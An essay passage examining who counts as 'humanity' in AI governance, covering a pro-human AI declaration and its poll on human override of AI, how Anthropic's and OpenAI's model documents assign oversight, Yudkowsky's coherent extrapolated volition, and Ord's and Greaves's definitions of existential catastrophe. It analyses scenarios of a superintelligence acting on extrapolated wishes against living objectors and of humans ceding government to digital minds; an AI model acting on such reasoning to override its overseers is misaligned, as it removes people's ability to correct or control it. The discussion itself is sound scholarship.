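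To comply, though, a company needs some idea of what would make a system deserve personhood. *The Future of Life Institute Endorses Avoiding the Creation of Digital Minds*, a critical forum post, argues that the clause bans sentient AI (AI capable of feeling) because a sentient system would deserve personhood. But sentience may not be enough, since pigs are sentient and legal systems generally don't treat them as persons. If personhood requires more than sentience, a company could build a system that suffers without breaking the rule. If sentience is enough, the company has to know which systems are sentient. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, another forum post, says experts are divided on whether AI could soon be conscious and are unlikely to agree any time soon.

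A supporter could reply that companies don't need an exact line. A hiker in fog can avoid a cliff without knowing where the edge is by staying well back. This is a good reply if useful AI systems are far from the line. If some are close to it, a wide safety margin would keep people from getting products they want, and companies would have a strong incentive to argue for a narrow one.

The clause also doesn't cover what happens if someone breaks it. The critical post points out that sentience might emerge without anyone intending it, and a government that rejected the declaration might create it on purpose. The first half of the principle would then deny personhood to a system that deserved it by the standard in the second half. The declaration avoids the membership question only while everyone obeys the clause, and even obeying it requires at least a rough answer to that question.

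Another problem is that the declaration sets no conditions for ending its ban on AI personhood, whereas its prohibition on superintelligence would end once there was public buy-in and a scientific consensus that people could build it safely. Suppose that in 2060 large majorities in every country vote to admit AI systems as citizens. The decision would have the democratic support that one principle requires, but another would forbid it, and the declaration doesn't rank the two. A ban that later generations could never lift would also be a form of lock-in. Legislatures can at least repeal the existing American statutes against AI personhood, which The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises for having no expiry date or scientific review.

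### What the poll asked

The institute, working with Tavern Research, polled 1,004 likely American voters about its principles on 19 and 20 February 2026. It weighted the online sample by gender, race, education, age, 2024 presidential vote and performance on attention checks, which included questions about made-up politicians. The margin of error was 4.7 percentage points.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), which contains the full results, gives these figures for the statements most relevant to membership and control. The second row adds up to 101% because of rounding.

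| Statement | Agree | Not sure | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans should have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, limit, and override AI systems" | 85% | 13% | 2% |
| "Humanity must remain in control of AI", and humans should choose what to delegate | 83% | 14% | 4% |
| AI development must not severely limit humanity's options or "irreversibly reduce our agency" | 72% | 21% | 7% |
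| AI systems must not get legal personhood, and people should not design them to deserve it | 70% | 17% | 13% |
| Decisions about AI's role in work, society and civic life "should require democratic support" | 66% | 24% | 10% |

Voters saw "Humanity must remain in control of AI", but the published principle omits "of AI". The difference matters because people could keep every AI system obedient and still lose control of their future to whoever gives the orders. The statement on personhood also combined two claims, that AI should not have legal personhood and that companies should not build AI that deserves it, so voters could not endorse only the first.

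In other questions, voters chose between two packages. One combined human control of AI with protection for children, privacy rights and accountable companies. The other combined fast progress, few rules and markets deciding what works. The first won by 80% to 10%, with 10% not sure. The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), a summary of the results, reports that 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Trump's chose it. Because the first package included so many popular ideas, the result doesn't show how much of its support was for human control itself.

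The general finding still seems solid. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports on the AI Policy Institute's June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off-switch for the most powerful systems, close to the 83% who backed prompt shutdown in the February poll. Americans clearly want people to be able to stop AI. But the February poll didn't ask them whether uploads are people or whether one country may decide for the rest, so their support for "humanity" can't settle either question.

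### Critics and replies

According to the critical forum post, a decision about creating sentient AI should come from international discussion, "not a bunch of Westerners in New Orleans". The participant biographies on the Future of Life Institute's conference website mostly support that description. Nearly all the organisations are American, though AI Safety Asia is one of a few exceptions. Nguyen reports that Javorsky answered the worry about representation by saying the organisers had to check their conclusions with "real people", which is why the poll mattered to her. That is a fair answer to doubts about whether the coalition speaks for Americans, but it doesn't show that the coalition speaks for anyone else. Still, anyone may draft a proposal, and organisations from several other countries have since signed this one.

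The same post suggests that the personhood ban was meant to stop companies from shifting blame onto their AI systems, or to prevent AI from concentrating power. It argues that lawmakers could address both concerns by placing AI systems inside legal structures covered by existing liability and antitrust law. This might work for liability, but a supporter of the ban could reply that the concern about power remains, because it is easier to withhold legal rights now than to take them back from AI systems that have used them to become rich.

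Other critics object to the institute's whole approach. TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*, an AFP report, describes figures in Silicon Valley and the White House who see its work as doom-mongering that will slow innovation and help China. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, replies that AI has "incredible opportunities" but that companies are openly trying to build systems that could replace every human job. If the critics' main concern is which country wins, they are defending control by one part of humanity, and to meet a test of human control they would need to explain why the rest should regard that control as their own.

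A last criticism is that the terms are vague. Tegmark faced it over the 2025 statement, whose conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence reappear almost unchanged in the declaration. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in*, he answers that lawyers can work out detailed wording once the political will for a ban exists. Many laws begin this way, and the answer is a reasonable defence of a loose term like "superintelligence", but a weaker one for "humanity". Bannon and the teachers' union can both sign "Humanity must remain in control" partly because the text doesn't specify who would exercise that control. They may find that they wanted different things when somebody has to draft the law.

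### Who may correct Claude and OpenAI's models

AI developers face a more practical version of the same question, because their models have to take instructions from somebody. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) covers the general-access versions of its model Claude, but some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it. According to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the constitution's first priority is that Claude should not undermine appropriate human means of overseeing AI during the current phase of development. That wording seems broad enough to cover oversight by a court or a regulator as well as by Anthropic.

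Claude weighs instructions from a narrower group. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* names three kinds of "principals": "Anthropic itself, the operators who build on our API, and the end users". "Operators" here means customers, many of them companies, who build products on Claude, rather than human supervisors. The list doesn't include governments or people who never use Claude but are affected by what it does.

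The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) repeats the company's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". This mission includes everyone, but as beneficiaries. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models should instead follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

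Having a model take instructions from identifiable people is safer than having it pursue humanity's benefit on its own initiative, because it would then have to act on its own view of what humanity needs and might overrule anyone who disagreed. Eight billion people also can't all instruct the same system. But as a result, both companies' documents give direct control to the company and its customers, and the wider public has to act through laws that bind the company.

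Those laws don't give everyone an equal say. A student in Nairobi who uses one of OpenAI's models can tell it what to do, within OpenAI's rules. Kenya's parliament could regulate how the company offers its models in Kenya. But the student can't vote for the American legislators who could regulate how the company trains those models.

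## Coherent extrapolated volition: whose wishes an AI should extrapolate

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, proposed that a superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed, and then act on the answer. This would give the student in Nairobi as large a share in the AI's goals as the people who build it. Yudkowsky co-founded the institute that published the essay, and he warned in it that he might scrap the idea within a year.

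*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later article on the AI alignment website Arbital, still presents extrapolated volition as the ideal goal for a superintelligence, but only for builders who are extremely confident that they can make a machine pursue a very complicated target. It recommends the goal for a project's second advanced AI, after the first has done a simpler job and removed the immediate danger. Nobody can run the procedure today, but unlike the Pro-Human AI Declaration, it has explicit rules for membership and admission.

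### From one person's wish to everyone's

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box A is his decision, but Yudkowsky would call box B his volition, because Fred would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Coherent extrapolated volition extends this idea to everyone in four steps.

1. The AI models each living person's mind, in as much detail as it needs to predict that person's wishes.
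2. It idealises the models and leaves the people themselves alone. It estimates what each person would want if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the person they wish to be, and had grown up for longer alongside everyone else. Suppose Fred plans to kill Steve and claims that Steve is dangerous. If Fred is really acting out of hatred, and a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, then killing Steve is not part of his volition.
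3. It acts where the idealised wishes agree. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would still want a rogue AI not to kill them, so the AI prevents that. People would still disagree about pizza toppings, so it leaves pizza alone. If the wishes are too chaotic to predict, it should stop safely instead of guessing.
4. It lets the result rewrite the procedure. The idealised population might prefer a different way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a constitution or no such AI at all.

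Agreement in the third step depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are, not only on how many people share them. Yudkowsky says that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, confused one held by 60%. A wish also counts for less if the AI can't predict it reliably, if it contradicts the person's other wishes, or if the person's present self would find it hard to understand. These problems weaken requests more than warnings. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for some incomprehensible reason, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

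While finishing the essay, Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules because he worried that they would make the programmers' first attempt too hard to replace. He now wanted a side that won strongly enough to be able to rewrite the whole procedure without compromising. The weighting rule is therefore incomplete. It counts everyone's wishes on the same terms, but the essay doesn't settle how large or determined a minority must be to stop a change.

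Whether any of this is human control is debatable. Yudkowsky thinks it is, because the goals come from human minds, and he expects direct voting to take over once people are wise enough for their decisions to match their volitions. Until then, though, the controlling population consists of models of people. He writes that between friends, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", but he doesn't hold a superintelligence to the same rule. Chin and colleagues' definition of control requires the ability to reset goals. Before direct voting starts, living people who objected to the AI's goals could not simply vote to change them, so the arrangement looks more like a very good trusteeship than human control.

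### The people alive at the start

The AI would extrapolate the wishes of all humans alive when it starts. There were about six billion people when Yudkowsky wrote. This group, the extrapolation base, includes the programmers on the same terms as everyone else, because they are "ordinary shmucks" who have not earned a larger vote.

Yudkowsky defends including all of humanity by imagining al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligence and fear making a terrible mistake. He would advise them to include the whole world. They would have to give him the same advice, since they couldn't expect him to include only Muslims. Both sides can accept including everyone because each fears whom the other would choose.

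The admission rule is part of the fourth step. The programmers start with the people who exist, and the extrapolated majority then decides whether to "extend citizenship to chimpanzees" in the next round. The rule is not limited to chimpanzees, so the majority could also admit artificial minds.

Extrapolated volition could also expel people from the group whose wishes count. Yudkowsky considers a case in which 80% of humanity remain selfish even after extrapolation, and he accepts that they might disenfranchise the other 20%. He declines to program in a protection against this because he thinks he is too likely to exclude something good by mistake.

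He also rejects a version in which the AI serves each person's wishes separately. That version would give people no way to change the rules for how their wishes interact, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent, whereas a collective procedure would let people vote to switch to an individual one.

People born later are outside the original base. Yudkowsky expects trillions of them or far more, but he believes at least some key decisions rightly belong to the people alive now. Whether those born later get a share depends on the outcome of the first round.

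### The ancient Greeks and the Last Judge

To explain why the programmers should leave so much open, Arbital asks what the ancient Greeks should have done if they had invented superintelligence. If they had programmed in their own values, it says, they would have asked for glorious deaths in battle. The example is unfair to the Greeks, but a list of today's liberal democratic values might look just as bad in a thousand years. The Greeks would have done better to describe how people improve their values, for instance by learning facts, hearing more arguments or understanding themselves better, and to let the AI follow that process wherever it led.

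But if the Greeks had checked the answer before acting on it, they would have seen a future without glorious deaths in battle and might have cancelled it. If they hadn't checked and the program had a fault, the AI might have destroyed them.

Yudkowsky had already asked, "should the past have a veto over the future?" He imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. Some would be horrified that federal law had imposed on every state the view that black people are people, and even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage. He thinks something about a good future is also certain to horrify people today.

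Yudkowsky tentatively suggests a Last Judge, one person of unusual tolerance who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Arbital adds that the judge might sit in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to adjust the next attempt to their own taste.

This is still a veto, and a Last Judge from 1800 might well have rejected the world of 2000. But the judge can't direct the outcome, so the worst a prejudiced one can do is leave the world without this AI. That would be tolerable if the world could wait, but Yudkowsky thought it couldn't, because he expected careless AI projects to kill everyone.

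People alive now could also bind future generations without any judge. Yudkowsky guesses that the first round will produce a bill of rights, which may be imposed on every later system "forever, even if we change our minds later". This would be the second test future, in which nobody can undo the founding generation's rules. The procedure is meant to prevent lock-in, but it allows lock-in if the idealised population chooses it.

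### Why the base stops at living humans

Some of Arbital's reasons for this boundary are about what is right or prudent, and others are about getting people to agree on one project instead of fighting over it. People can agree more easily if there is a Schelling point, an option that stands out so clearly that they settle on it without negotiating. Arbital presents "everyone alive" as one.

| Group | In the base? | What is right or prudent | What people can agree on |
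|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | No | Humans may be wrong about their moral importance and can protect or admit them later; their extrapolated wishes may be very strange | They don't sponsor the project and can't object; people who care less about animals might call their inclusion unfair |
| All sapient beings in the universe and beyond | No | Many may have wishes as alien as a parasitic wasp's; humans can admit them later | They aren't here to withdraw support |
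| The dead | No | Humans can admit them later if that seems kind or fair | They can't object; "everyone alive" is a simple line |
| Infants, uncontacted tribes, recoverable cryonics patients | Yes | Ignoring powerless living people is worse than ignoring the dead; they will live in the future that the AI shapes | Their relatives might take offence; including them keeps the line simple |

Arbital recognises that the prudential reasons for leaving out animals would also justify leaving out everyone except the programmers. If "we can admit them later" justified excluding chimpanzees, the programmers could also exclude eight billion people and trust their own idealised selves to add them if that was right. The possibility that extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible is a reason to exclude other people too. Arbital therefore relies heavily on the point that other people, unlike other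 mammals, can get angry or withdraw their support.

The power to object doesn't explain why an uncontacted tribe should be included. Its members have never heard of the project, and they may have no relatives elsewhere to take offence. Arbital's moral reason is that ignoring them would be "jerkish", but a cow is also alive and powerless, and it may also live in the future that the AI shapes. "All living humans" is a simpler criterion than "all living humans who have heard of AI", which favours including the tribe, but "all living mammals" is fairly simple too. Anyone who wants to include the tribe but not the cow needs a reason why humans have a stronger claim.

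Cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains were frozen after legal death in the hope of reviving them, also make the line harder to draw. If two women died on the same day in 1990 and only one was frozen, only the frozen woman might count as part of humanity for this purpose, and her membership would depend on whether future doctors could revive her.

### When 90 per cent would accept slavery

Arbital's hardest case is a version of Yudkowsky's selfish majority. Suppose that under any reasonable extrapolation, 90% of people would endorse a world in which they had rights themselves but could create artificial people and hurt or enslave them. They would enjoy this power so much that their wishes would outweigh even the strong objections of the other 10%. The people building the AI are in the 10%, and they want to be fair to the majority but also have to consider what is fair to the artificial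 people.

Arbital suggests the following remedy:

1. Extrapolate everyone and predict what they would choose.
2. Extrapolate only the people who contributed to the project, weighted by contribution, and let them approve or reject the result. If they approve, the AI carries it out.
3. If they reject it, extrapolate everyone again, but discard the parts of people's idealised decision-making that would ignore others' wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power.
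4. Let the contributors approve or reject this fallback. If they reject it as well, the AI shuts down.

The contributors are supposed to judge whether an outcome is too horrible to allow, and the AI models them without any hope that refusing would get them something better. Arbital presents the fallback as poetic justice, since people who would have acted without regard for others can't reasonably complain when the builders leave that part of them out.

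The remedy gives up some equality. Suppose 2,000 people contribute to the project and one provides 30% of its money. In the first extrapolation, the funder and the student in Nairobi each count as one person in eight billion. In the two votes, the funder might count for 30%, depending on how the project measures contributions, and the student for nothing. The fallback could also reduce most people's influence, by a standard that the builders wrote.

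The contributors' power is at least narrow, since they can only bring about the original result, the fallback or a shutdown. Yudkowsky suggested in 2004 that programmers might fairly have three tries at defining the procedure, which he put at 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). A choice among three results also amounts to 1.6 bits. But bits measure how many options someone has, not how much is at stake. For example, a king who can only sign or refuse each law has one bit of influence per law, but he can still keep women from voting for as long as he lives by refusing any law that would allow it.

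The fallback may also fail in the case it is meant for. Suppose a man would treat every human kindly even if he had unlimited power, but sees nothing wrong with owning artificial people. The filter discards this part of him only if artificial people count as "others". If they don't, the fallback could produce the same slave society. If they do, the programmers have already decided that artificial people matter, a question they meant to leave to humanity. The contributors could still vote no, so the artificial people's safety would depend on the builders' consciences.

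Another approach is to set some rules that no vote can change. *Position* (2026), a paper on what to align AI with, proposes a minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that would hold even if idealised humanity wanted otherwise. This minimum would stop an AI from deceiving people for their own good, but it might not stop slavery, which has often been legal.

Yudkowsky refused to write a list of inalienable rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten wrong. A ban on slavery still seems less likely than most to be a mistake. It would also depart less from equality than a contributors' vote would, because it would bind the builders along with everyone else.

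### Rival weightings and a smaller base

A reader's comment below the Arbital article challenges the claim that "everyone alive, equally" stands out. It lists five people who each want a different rule:

- Alice wants equal weight for every living person.
- Bob wants equal weight for every creature whose wishes an AI could plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, wants weight in proportion to current influence.
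- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, wants equal weight for every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, wants weight for the people who would have existed in future generations.

The commenter thinks none of these is a strong Schelling point. If the aim is to prevent conflict, the natural rule would give each person enough influence to keep them from sabotaging the project. Equal weights do the opposite by greatly reducing the influence of nearly every researcher, investor and regulator involved.

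This is a good objection to the argument from agreement, but Alice's rule has one practical advantage, which is that inspectors could check it with something close to a census. Carol's rule needs a measure of influence, Dennis's needs access to minds that no longer exist, and Evelyn's needs a list of people whose existence may depend on what the AI does.

Equal membership doesn't guarantee equal power either. In a note added to the article in 2023, Yudkowsky discusses Thomas Cederborg's criticism of one way to combine wishes, in which idealised people bargain and a randomly chosen person becomes dictator if they fail to agree. Suppose a good future has a value of 1 for each person, and 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in a hell with a value of −100. For everyone else, the expected value of failing to agree is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. They would be better off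 getting nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in exchange for doing no harm. Yudkowsky agrees that this is reason enough not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

The base could also be limited to a select group, such as Nobel laureates in the sciences. The AI would have fewer minds to model, and they might disagree less, making a coherent answer more likely. But the procedure already imagines everyone as better informed and quicker, and being a good scientist is weak evidence of good character. A random sample of 10,000 people would save almost as much work without favouring anyone.

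In reply to a reader who thought a rare group might have the best vision, Yudkowsky says that programmers who choose humanity's wisest members are "taking over the world by proxy". He argues that if even the best people aren't good enough as they are, the AI will have to extrapolate their wishes anyway, so it may as well extrapolate everyone's.

### Moret's case for all sentient beings

Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues that an AI should extrapolate the wishes of a far larger group, including animals and digital minds. If an AI extrapolated only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive of the company that built it, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. Idealised men might decide to treat women fairly, but few people would accept the risk that they wouldn't. Moret argues that excluding animals and digital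 minds is wrong for similar reasons. He thinks they face a greater risk, because people care less about beings unlike themselves and already inflict enormous suffering on farm animals for a slight benefit in taste. Digital minds might also be easy to copy, so neglect could cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

His alternative, sentientist coherent extrapolated volition, would include every sentient being and automatically add new ones as they came into existence. He rejects a version in which the AI serves whoever will exist after it acts, because the AI could then create vast numbers of digital minds with easily satisfied wishes and focus on satisfying those minds. In his version, the current members' wishes determine which minds the AI creates, and the members know that every new mind's wishes will count too.

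This protects the membership as a whole better than it protects a minority. A majority could approve the creation of a billion minds that agree with it and then win every later dispute, like the club member who admits 101 friends. Moret expects idealised members to foresee the harm in flooding the base with worthless wishes, but a majority might foresee that it would win those disputes and want that outcome.

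Arbital's warning about strange wishes also applies here, since many animals want to eat other animals. Moret replies that the victims' desire not to suffer would weigh heavily against this. That reply relies partly on the number of victims, but counting by numbers would also favor ants, which outnumber people by more than a million to one. Even if an AI discounted each ant's wishes to 1% because ants might not be sentient, ants would together have more than 10,000 times humanity's weight. Moret's version would need a weighting rule that treated an ant's wishes as far weaker than a person's, and ants couldn't help choose that rule.

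Moret doesn't claim that anyone should definitely build his version. A small error might result in huge numbers of digital minds whose suffering is overlooked, and a fight with people who prefer a human base might leave animals worse off. His version would also fail most human-control tests by design, because humans would be a small minority of the controlling population, though he would probably count that in its favour.

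### Whether the base only reflects power

Moret also objects that present people are included because they hold power. If earlier generations had decided whom to include by what the powerful found acceptable, they would have left out many powerless humans.

A defender can reply that the base lists the people whose cooperation the project needs, not the people who matter most, and that each of them can use their share to protect others. According to Arbital, this should be enough to protect animals, because few people would gain much from hurting them once superintelligence exists, and even a small group that strongly objected could prevent it.

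The reply explains why a project might include Chinese voters and American investors before it includes squirrels. But if who gets a share depends on whose cooperation is needed, the size of each share should too. A head of state can obstruct an AI project far more than a farmer can, yet the proposal gives them equal weight. Defenders of equal weight therefore need a belief in human equality as well as an argument about bargaining, and Moret can fairly ask why that equality should extend only to humans.

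### Whether insiders can settle who else belongs

Someone has to choose the first list, and Yudkowsky doesn't claim that humanity voted for it. The lack of a vote is not an objection by itself, because a decision can be democratic even if the rules for making it were not, as Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson showed with their example of an abdicating monarch. The harder question is whether the first list affects the last one.

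If men alone, all living humans, or all humans and chimpanzees would eventually settle on the same membership, insiders could be trusted to decide whom to admit, and the choice of whose wishes to extrapolate first would matter little in the long run. But men alone might keep women out for good, or humans might keep out chimpanzees whom a mixed group would have welcomed. The starting group would then decide the outcome, and no amount of extrapolation from its wishes could show that it was the right group to start with. Yudkowsky writes that different starting definitions might lead to different stable endpoints. He is fairly relaxed about this as long as each endpoint is a nice place to live, but an excluded being might live somewhere less nice.

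Other researchers doubt that there is an endpoint to find. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on AI and human flourishing, doesn't assume that flourishing leads to a single coherent endpoint, and it expects many people and institutions to keep pursuing different goals. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects as unhelpful the idea that humanity has a hidden goal that AI must help people discover. If these researchers are right, there is little reason to expect different extrapolation bases to agree on whom to admit.

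All-male parliaments eventually gave women the vote, so insiders can open up a group whose membership benefits them. But women had usually campaigned for decades by then, and they could argue, march and refuse to pay taxes. Chimpanzees can't do any of these things, and Yudkowsky's procedure replaces that pressure with insiders who know more and have thought for longer. This may work better for beings that will never be able to protest, but it still leaves the decision with people who may lose influence by admitting them.

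Letting insiders decide whom to admit therefore leaves the boundary problem mostly unsolved, but it means a mistake in the first list needn't be final. To keep that advantage, the procedure would have to prevent the first majority from closing admission for good or expelling the people who disagree with it. Yudkowsky left both options open because he didn't trust himself to decide for humanity.

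## Toby Ord's definition of humanity in existential risk

Yudkowsky's procedure starts with the people alive today and lets them decide whether to include anyone else. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, uses "humanity" in a sense that can include non-humans from the start. The book is about existential risks, which he defines as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". That potential would be destroyed by extinction, by a collapse from which civilisation never recovered, or by an unrecoverable dystopia, which Ord describes as a civilisation "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

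People who want to prevent existential catastrophes and people who want humans to stay in control will often support the same policies. They can still disagree about whether a particular future is a success, because Ord's definition depends on how much good the future can hold rather than on whether humans control it.

### Three ways to define humanity

The simplest definition is biological. Humanity is the species *Homo sapiens*, and it ends when the last member dies.

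The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a wider definition than Ord. In his foundational 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*, he wrote about threats to "the potential of Earth-originating intelligent life". His 2013 definition covers the "premature extinction" of such life and "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". He left the human species out of the definition because he saw no reason to think that the biological concept of a species "tracks what we have reason to value".

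Ord focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons. If we "somehow give rise to new kinds of moral agents", he wants the word "humanity" to include them too. He explains this in a passage quoted in *Existential risks are not just about humanity*, a forum post by MichaelA (2020).

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) considers Bostrom's and Ord's definitions essentially equivalent. She reads "humanity" in this literature as shorthand for Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient. The definitions agree about most cases but differ about unusual minds.

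| Being | *Homo sapiens* | Bostrom | Ord | Greaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Our descendants, after evolving into a new species that can still reason morally and feel | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI system we build that is intelligent but feels nothing | No | Probably | Only if a moral agent needn't have feelings | No |
| An AI system we build that is intelligent and feels, but ignores moral reasons | No | Probably | No | Yes |
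| An intelligent, feeling, moral species that evolves from rats after humans die out | No | Yes, read literally | No, since we didn't give rise to it | Yes, read literally |

Bostrom probably didn't intend the literal reading of the last row. MichaelA quotes him writing in 2009 that the fate of such a substitute species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". MichaelA therefore prefers to speak of humanity and its "descendants".

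Ord's definition allows that beings other than humans and their descendants matter. Humanity's potential includes what it can do for animals and other creatures, so they count as beneficiaries of what moral agents do. Ord's "humanity" therefore looks a little like a controlling population, since it consists of the beings who can act, but he doesn't require each of these beings to have a share in decisions.

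### Greaves's case against species extinction

Greaves starts with a definition of existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, then revises it to fix one problem at a time.

1. Humanity will die out eventually, if only because the universe will run down. Extinction is a catastrophe only if it comes early, so the definition needs the word "premature".
2. Human extinction would be especially bad because humans have a high capacity for well-being, and enough intelligence to develop technology and perhaps settle other planets. Successors with the same properties could replace *Homo sapiens* without catastrophe from an impartial point of view. She includes genetically enhanced people, AI systems and even a competing species that had mutated.
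3. If these beings moved to other planets and flourished there, leaving Earth empty wouldn't be a catastrophe. But a flourishing alien civilisation wouldn't make up for the loss of everyone from Earth. The definition should therefore specify where the life comes from, not where it lives.

This leaves "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Greaves considers this the best definition based on extinction, but still too narrow. Nuclear war could permanently reduce humanity to a small population of subsistence farmers, or a totalitarian regime could use advanced technology to rule everyone forever. Neither would be an extinction, but both might be about as bad as one.

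She therefore prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Expected value is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. The baseline for measuring the fraction is humanity's immediate and painless extinction.

Ord speaks of lost potential, which might mean the value of the best future still possible. Greaves objects to this reading with the example of a dictatorship that is almost certain to last until humans die out but has a 1% chance of falling. Suppose that extinction is worth 0, the dictatorship 2 and the best future 100, and that humanity's prospects were worth 60 before the takeover. Their expected value is now 0.99 × 2 + 0.01 × 100, or 2.98. Humanity has lost 95% of its expected value, but its potential in this sense hasn't fallen, because the best possible future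 is still worth 100.

In another of her cases, AI makes a dictatorship permanent, but only the dictator's inner circle knows. Everyone else still reasonably hopes that the resistance will win. Greaves thinks the catastrophe happens at the takeover, because finding out later only reveals a loss that has already happened. A test of human control likewise has to count control as lost once recovering it becomes impossible, because people may still believe they will recover it.

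### A species, a set of persons or a cooperating whole

In *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns asks what would have to survive for humanity to survive. In a case she calls Last Man Standing, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman alive. They can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. The species still exists, but she doubts that people who worry about existential risk would be reassured to hear that "a few happy people survived". A utilitarian who adds up happiness would prefer two good lives to none, but most people would probably agree with her that something has been lost even though the species survives.

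She gives two more cases in which she thinks humanity has ended even though the species survives. In one, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason, and with it science, art and complex language. In the other, which she calls Hell on Earth, every human life is wretched.

Humanity seems to persist as its members are replaced. Everyone alive in 1850 has died, but nobody thinks that humanity died out with them. This makes it hard to define humanity as the set of everyone alive, because that set changes with every birth and death.

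A third possibility is that humanity is a cooperating whole that outlasts its members. Ord writes that in ecological terms "it is not a human that is remarkable, but humanity". A person alone in the wilderness might survive but would hardly dominate. People came to dominate by cooperating in bands and passing on what they learned. Without this, they could not have made even a crude iron shovel. Finneron-Burns notes that humanity in this sense could remain the same thing even if every person were replaced. She compares it to a forest, which can outlive all its trees as long as new ones grow.

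The philosopher Johann Frick, whom she discusses, imagines generations that follow one another without knowing that earlier ones existed, so that each starts from scratch. There would be plenty of people, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" would be gone. This case supports defining humanity as the cooperating whole rather than as the species or the set of persons.

The cooperating whole seems the best account of what survives over centuries, but it can't act for itself. Somebody has to act for it, and a government could override every living person in the name of humanity's long-term future. Finneron-Burns warns of a milder conflict, in which preventing a climate catastrophe might require such large sacrifices that people suffer for the sake of the species' survival. A test of human control therefore still has to name the people who share control, even if it expects them to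 look after a humanity that will outlast them.

Finneron-Burns herself defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing. This definition explains all three of her cases, but it would be a bad rule for deciding who counts as humanity. In Hell on Earth, billions of miserable people would not count, although they would have every reason to demand control over their future. A better view is that flourishing makes humanity valuable, but humanity can exist without it. Finneron-Burns draws this distinction when she discusses Frick, but still includes flourishing in her definition.

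### Potential without control, and control without potential

Suppose that in 2150, people permanently hand over government to digital minds they have created. The new rulers understand moral arguments and act on them. They end disease, treat animals well and settle a thousand planets. Biological humans live comfortably but have no vote.

If these minds count as our descendants, humanity in Ord's sense has kept its potential and is using it well. The same future fails a control test that counts only biological humans. Self-government may itself be valuable, in which case some potential has been lost, but the loss would be an existential catastrophe only if self-government accounted for a large part of everything worth having.

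Suppose that in 2150 every adult has an equal vote for a world parliament, and every AI system obeys it. The voters like cheap meat, and they keep a trillion animals in cramped cages. At each election, 80% of voters reject reform, along with any plan to settle other planets. Biological humans have full control, but if animal suffering counts for much, they have wasted most of the future's potential. Ord lists the treatment of billions of animals in the meat industry among today's injustices. According to an article on the EA Forum, a site for the effective altruism movement, he also uses the term "desired dystopias" for dystopias that most or all of the people living in them want.

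Whether these voters have destroyed humanity's potential or only neglected it depends on what "potential" means. If it means how well things would go if humanity behaved as well as possible, they have destroyed none of it, because they could change their minds at the next election. Greaves rejects that reading, arguing that many catastrophes, including permanent dictatorships, are catastrophes precisely because people are not expected to behave well. Under her expected-value definition, a decision that cut the chance of reform to 1% could be as disastrous as the dictator's takeover.

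That seems right if the aim is to measure value. But it puts a stubborn electorate and a tyrant in the same category, and a test of human control is partly meant to tell them apart. Vinding's *Thoughts on AI pause* makes a related criticism, that people debating an AI pause tend to assume the outcome is good if humanity keeps control and bad if it doesn't.

People might waste the future without being cruel or even careless. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* restates an earlier argument that, without serious, coordinated efforts to reach the best futures, only a narrow range of likely futures would achieve most of the possible value. The essay adds that people may still be likely to hit a narrow target if they aim for it. Very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Human control would let people aim for a good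 future, but they would also need the motivation to do so.

### Whether species should matter

The best argument for the wide definition is that a being's species doesn't determine how much it matters. Our descendants might slowly evolve until they could no longer have children with people like us. Bostrom points out that this needn't be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. There would be no moment when disaster struck, because each generation would raise the next much as people do now. And if those descendants could love, suffer and keep promises, it would be odd to mourn a change in their genes as the end of humanity.

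Evolution is an easy case, though, because it displaces nobody. Humanity can change species by evolving, but it doesn't follow that a company can build humanity's successors in a data centre.

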